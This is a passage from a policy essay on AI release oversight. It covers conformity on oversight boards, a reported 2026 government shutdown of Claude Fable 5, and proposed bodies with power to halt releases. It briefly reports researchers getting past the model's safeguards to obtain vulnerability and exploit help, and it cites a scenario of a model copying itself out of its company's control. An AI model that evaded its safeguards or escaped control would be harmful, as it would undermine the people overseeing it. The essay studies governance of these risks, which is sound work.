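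The pattern was most likely on boards whose members had different backgrounds and few friendships with each other, although people often blame a board's silence on its members being too close. A director who knows a colleague well can better guess what that colleague thinks, and has less to fear from asking. Friendships among directors may therefore help, but the Chinese evidence suggests that friendships with the chief executive may hurt.

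AI oversight boards are especially prone to failing to act together because they need technical, legal and ethical expertise, so their members often have little in common. Choosing members who are more alike would lose that expertise. The company could instead let members meet regularly without executives present, starting well before any difficult vote.

### Choosing a remedy

An anonymous poll before any discussion is probably the most useful step against social pressure. Unlike a simultaneous vote, it shows doubters in advance how many allies they have. Westphal similarly suggests having members anonymously write down a strategy's pros and cons for a leader to read to the group.

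A secret ballot gives less protection on a small committee than it seems to. On a committee of five, if everyone knows that the head of product and the partner firm's engineer want to launch, a single vote for a halt must have come from one of the other three, but management can't tell which one. If all three vote for a halt, management can identify them, but the halt has passed. The ballot therefore hides members best when their objection fails, which is the outcome a first mover fears.

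A board can also appoint one member as devil's advocate to argue against the release, and that member then doesn't have to explain why they are being difficult. Asch's results suggest that even weak arguments from the advocate can help other members object. But the students in his experiments thought the dissenter was sincere, and directors may be less encouraged by a colleague they know was assigned the role. It would help to choose someone who actually has doubts about the release.

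The obvious remedy for institutional incentives is to appoint members who own no shares and don't depend on the executives whose products they review. The Chinese results also support a single fixed term, as long as management can't end it early. A legal duty can remove a member's excuse for putting investors first, as it does for directors of OpenAI's commercial company on safety questions. Moderate penalties for negligence can make members take that duty seriously.

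None of this would necessarily make members speak up. The Israeli directors received flat fees and had little to gain from pleasing investors, yet they voted with the chief executive nearly every time. The anonymous poll may be as necessary for a board of disinterested experts as selling shares is for a board of shareholders.

### Secrecy and accountability

Secret votes also have a serious disadvantage, because nobody outside the board can tell which directors did their job. In China, dissent rarely blocked a proposal, so its main effect was to warn people outside the boardroom. Share prices fell by 2 to 2.6% on average around the time companies disclosed a dissenting vote. News coverage that week rose to more than four times its normal level, and the regulator almost always investigated. With a secret ballot, investors would have learned less, and the regulator couldn't have treated dissenters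 more leniently than the directors who approved a bad proposal.

But publishing the discussion as well as the vote can discourage disagreement. The US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee already published its members' votes, and in 1993 it agreed to release transcripts of its past meetings too, after a five-year delay. Many members hadn't known detailed transcripts existed. The economists Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in 2008 that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chair, Alan Greenspan, once they knew the public would eventually read what they said. Greenspan's growing reputation might explain some of this change.

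In 2018 Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used software to analyze what members talked about before and after the change. They found evidence that publicity made less experienced members better prepared but also more inclined to conform. Their measure of members' influence on the debate suggested that the preparation mattered more than the conformity. So publishing a discussion can improve it overall even if it reduces open disagreement.

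If an AI board follows an anonymous poll with a named vote, it could keep the early discussion private and publish only the final votes, with each member's reasons. If publishing those reasons immediately would be dangerous, for example because they describe how to get a model to attack a power grid, the company could send them to a regulator at once and publish them after fixing the problem. Members would still have to answer for their final votes, but they could say they were unsure in the first meeting without having that made public.

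## Proposed outside bodies with power to stop a release

An outside body that can stop a release could spare a company's board from having to object first. Its members don't depend on the company's executives for reappointment, and it can stop rivals' models too. In June 2026 the US government forced a leading AI model off the market three days after its release. The heads of two AI companies and a panel of experts in California have since made or refined proposals for a more orderly way to do this. The European Union already has an expert panel that can start a process that could lead to a halt.

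### The shutdown of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against hacking, and Claude Mythos 5, for a few trusted organizations, had fewer. The Miami Herald cited a person close to the company as saying that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order signed by Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a license. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't check users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let some US organizations use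 Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on a rule meant to keep technology from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Both were questionable grounds for controlling an AI model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and had long held that using software remotely was not an export. A customer sued, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his authority. But Anthropic had complied within hours, so the action took effect before any court had ruled on whether he had that authority.

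The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found that they could do the same tasks. If that is right, this was a false halt, because attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

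Anthropic is hardly a neutral judge of this, but it reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of Lutnick's own department, considered both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told Congress the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. The shutdown also led Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

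### What a single authority gains and loses

The main gain was speed. Kessler said that such an order, unlike an ordinary export license, needs no sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Lutnick didn't have to find allies, so fear of moving first was unlikely to stop him. Amazon's researchers only had to find the problem, and somebody else took responsibility for acting on it.

But those other departments might have caught a mistake. When one official can order a halt alone, that official's error is enough to cause a false halt, just as one member's error is when every board member has a veto. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence of the problem and no detailed reasons.

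A second opinion needn't delay an emergency order if it comes afterwards. Suppose an official can immediately stop 70% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, but each order lapses after a week unless a second office, judging independently and with the same accuracy, confirms it. After the week, only 1% of safe models are still off the market, along with 49% of dangerous ones. The drawback is that 21% of dangerous models return, though their developers have had a week to fix them.

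The order also applied to only one company. Rival models that Anthropic said could do the same tasks stayed on sale. OpenAI was not under an order, but responded to this one by agreeing to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to partners vetted by the government, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

That could be useful deterrence or intimidation. The R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that the government now had "a standing policy tool" against any company that "becomes inconvenient", TechCentral reported. The government had already put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after a dispute over military uses of its models. There is no evidence that this motivated the June order, but outsiders can't easily rule it out without a published standard. People may also become more reluctant to report flaws if a minor one could shut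 down a model worldwide.

### Four designs compared

Two of the proposals come from people who run AI companies. In June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for a federal agency, like the one that regulates aircraft, with the power to block or reverse a release. Anthropic set out the details in a separate policy framework (Anthropic, 2026). In July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*.

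In November a panel convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended giving the state an emergency shutdown power, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The European Union's scientific panel is the only one of the four that exists. It can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" about a model.

| Design | Who decides | What triggers action | Majority needed | Who has to act first |
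|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | A mostly independent board, with industry, government and open-source representatives | A model fails the body's tests; no pass mark yet | Not stated | Companies that volunteer their models for review |
| Amodei's federal agency | Government officials, possibly with a court | A missing or inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Not stated | Mostly the outside evaluator |
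| California's shutdown power | State officials, not yet specified | A company refuses to contain a dangerous system | Not stated | Whoever reports the danger, then the official |
| EU scientific panel | The Commission, after an alert from the panel's 60 experts | Reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level | 31 of 60 for an alert | The experts who draft the alert |

Only the European design has a stated voting rule. The other three could turn out to be a single official, a committee that decides by majority, or a body that decides more slowly.

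### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis proposes a body based on FINRA, a private, industry-funded organization that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. Companies with the most capable models would share them with the new body up to 30 days before release so it could test them for dangers such as hacking, biological weapons and deception. This would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among companies, but Hassabis doesn't explain who would decide that one was necessary.

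During the voluntary phase, a company that submits its model for review risks a delay that a rival can avoid by not taking part. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, argued that "voluntary compliance means the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard." Mandatory review would solve this problem among companies selling in America. It is less clear how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit models that anyone can download.

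Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a majority of the board to be independent. The size of that majority matters a great deal. Suppose the board has eleven members, six of them independent, and a halt needs six votes. If the other five always oppose halts, the six must be unanimous. By the formula in the five-member model, each should then vote for a halt only if the gain from a successful halt is more than five times the loss from a failed one. With eight independent members, two can disagree, and the required ratio of gain to loss falls to about 1.7. The board could also require six votes to approve a release, so that abstentions would no longer make a release more likely.

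The industry representatives might not always oppose halts. A Google representative might be happy to delay an OpenAI model. That is also a conflict of interest, so it would be safer to let company representatives advise on the tests but not vote on individual models.

The companies would pay for most of the body's work, so they could gain influence over it even without votes. Hatheway (2026) raised a related objection to an earlier government plan in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, arguing that a review the companies help design isn't independent and that most people who could do the testing already work for them. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go into the private sector, and companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power.

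Hassabis hopes that generous funding would attract good staff and let the body write tests that companies haven't seen. This might work, but only if companies can't cut the funding after an unwelcome result. A compulsory fee would be much safer than annual contributions.

### Amodei's federal agency

Amodei wants the power to block models to rest with government. Under Anthropic's framework, an agency could act in four situations:

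1. The company hasn't published the required safety reports or evaluations.
2. The evaluator wasn't qualified or independent enough.
3. The evaluator didn't have enough time or access.
4. The company's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The first three are much easier to establish than the fourth. An official could object that an evaluator had only four days with a model, without proving that the model was dangerous. OpenAI's safety committee similarly got delays by asking for more data.

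The framework also offers lawmakers several ways to restrain the agency. They could forbid it to act on its own view of the risk, or make it go to court for every penalty. In an emergency, the agency could impose a temporary order that lapses unless a court upholds it, like the week-long order in the earlier example.

Under the strictest version of Anthropic's proposal, the government probably couldn't have shut down Fable 5 in June. Pre-release tests had found its safeguards strong, so the agency would have needed a new finding from the company or an evaluator. That requirement would have prevented a mistaken halt if Anthropic's account is correct, but it could have delayed a necessary one by days if the Amazon technique had exposed something worse. The agency's other main remedy is to ban a company's next models until it corrects the violation. It would restrict models already in use only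 in extreme cases. Anthropic has an interest in making these limits tight because they would apply to its own future regulator.

These limits move much of the first-mover problem to the evaluator. If the agency can't rely on its own judgment, an outside evaluator has to be the first to write that a model is too dangerous.

### Auditors who want to be hired again

An evaluator that a company chooses and pays has a reason not to report findings that would stop a release. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. METR gets model access and computing credits from companies whose models it evaluates.

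Letting the company choose its auditor makes this worse even if every auditor is honest. Suppose five auditors would each pass a dangerous model 30% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If the company can go from one to the next until one passes the model, it succeeds 83% of the time, compared with 30% if a regulator assigns a single auditor.

Anthropic's framework and the California panel both suggest that government could assign auditors. Anthropic would have agencies rate auditors and assign the highest-rated ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. The panel would also have the state license auditors and revoke the licenses of those who lose their independence.

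Assigning auditors to companies wouldn't remove all of the pressure on the auditors. There are few qualified auditors, so each would audit the same companies repeatedly, and a company can make work difficult for an auditor it dislikes by answering questions slowly. Anthropic's proposal that an evaluator's lack of access should itself be grounds for action would help with this kind of obstruction.

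### California's emergency shutdown power

California's panel had four members, including the AI governance scholar Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official. They recommended letting state officials order an immediate shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Companies would have to demonstrate in advance that they could switch their models off, and they would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

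Because the power applies only after a refusal, the company has a chance to fix the problem first. Anthropic would probably have avoided a shutdown in June under such a rule, since it was willing to block the Amazon technique. But a company may take action that an official considers inadequate, or insist that the system isn't dangerous. Somebody would then have to decide, perhaps within hours, whether that counts as a refusal.

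A government official who wrongly orders a shutdown will be blamed for cutting off millions of users, while one who waits can say that the company was still cooperating. Officials therefore also have a first-mover fear, which a written standard for what counts as containment would reduce.

The panel would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. None of this is law yet. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work quickly with the legislature on "real shutdown authority".

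### Sixty experts in Europe

The EU's panel is much larger than any board in the earlier cases. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Members can't work for an AI model provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They may issue an alert if they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that it is powerful enough to fall under the stricter rules for models with "systemic risk".

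An alert doesn't stop a release by itself, but it allows the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model and then require measures, which under the AI Act can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The Commission can also act without an alert. In late August it asked more than 30 companies about their safety measures, Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported, and by October it was reviewing the answers.

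The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel's members for an alert, which is 31 of 60 however many take part. By the earlier formula, an expert should back an alert if a successful one is worth more than the loss from a failed one. If 15 experts don't take part, the other 45 still need 31 votes, and a successful alert must then be worth twice the loss for an expert to back it.

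The regulation allows the panel to vote by "silence procedure", in which a proposal usually passes unless members object by a deadline. If the panel used it for alerts, experts who were too busy or timid to respond would count in favor of acting, whereas on most boards their silence helps the release go ahead. This would make alerts far easier to issue and probably produce more false ones.

An expert can also take smaller steps first. Three members can ask the chair for a public hearing with outside groups. A third of the members, 20 experts, can back a request for information from a company, though the EU's AI Office may refuse it. A worried expert can therefore find out who else is worried before asking 31 people to accuse a company of endangering Europe.

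The regulation gives experts little reward for starting this process. They can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but they are paid only for tasks the AI Office requests. The Commission also decides whether to renew their two-year terms. Their position resembles that of the Chinese directors who dissented less while they could still hope for reappointment, except that the Commission may welcome an alert where a company's management would not.

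The panel doesn't appear to have issued an alert so far. It first met in person on 23 November, at its second regular meeting, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Six months without an alert from a new panel is weak evidence of anything, especially since the Commission gained its power to fine these companies only in August.

### Plans filed before a crisis

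All four designs would work better if people had agreed beforehand on what should trigger a halt. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026), argues that AI companies have put most of their effort into preventing disasters and very little into deciding who would do what if prevention failed. Each company would benefit if all were prepared but would have to pay for its own preparations, so they all do too little. In a crisis, companies and governments would be discussing their responses for the first time, without knowing what the others intended.

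Mengesha cites experiments based on climate change in which groups had to contribute enough to avoid a catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when players didn't know where the dangerous threshold was. They wanted to cooperate, but each expected the others to contribute less. Boards have much the same problem when they can't tell how bad a test result has to be before colleagues will act.

The proposed remedy is a public register. An authority would publish scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would use. Independent experts would choose the scenarios and look for gaps. Access to the plans could be limited to the organizations involved, which would still let them know what to expect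 from each other.

To give themselves a reason to follow the plans, companies could post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. In the earlier two-member stag hunt, a member who would lose 2 by objecting alone needed a 40% chance that the colleague would object. If each member also felt a forfeited bond as a loss of 5, a 20% chance would be enough, because going along with the release would then bring a loss too.

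A filed plan might have made the Fable 5 shutdown less chaotic. Lutnick's department would have had to state in advance how serious a flaw justified an emergency order, and Anthropic could have prepared a way to restrict foreign users without cutting off everybody. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since started drafting a scale for such flaws. It would measure how much a technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easily attackers could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on how much it adds to existing tools. Officials might have scored it differently, but they and Anthropic would have been arguing about the same question.

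Mengesha acknowledges several ways the register could fail. Companies might file impressive plans they don't intend to carry out, or influence the choice of scenarios to keep out awkward ones. Everyone might also become too confident because a plan exists. Triggers that are too sensitive would produce false alarms, and after a few of those, people would want to relax the triggers.

Somebody has to decide that the bond's trigger was met, and a company about to lose a large sum will dispute that decision. A numerical test score would leave little to dispute, but the scenarios that worry Mengesha most, such as a cyberattack that spreads into biological laboratories, have no such score. For those, the register would still need a person or panel willing to be the first to declare an emergency.
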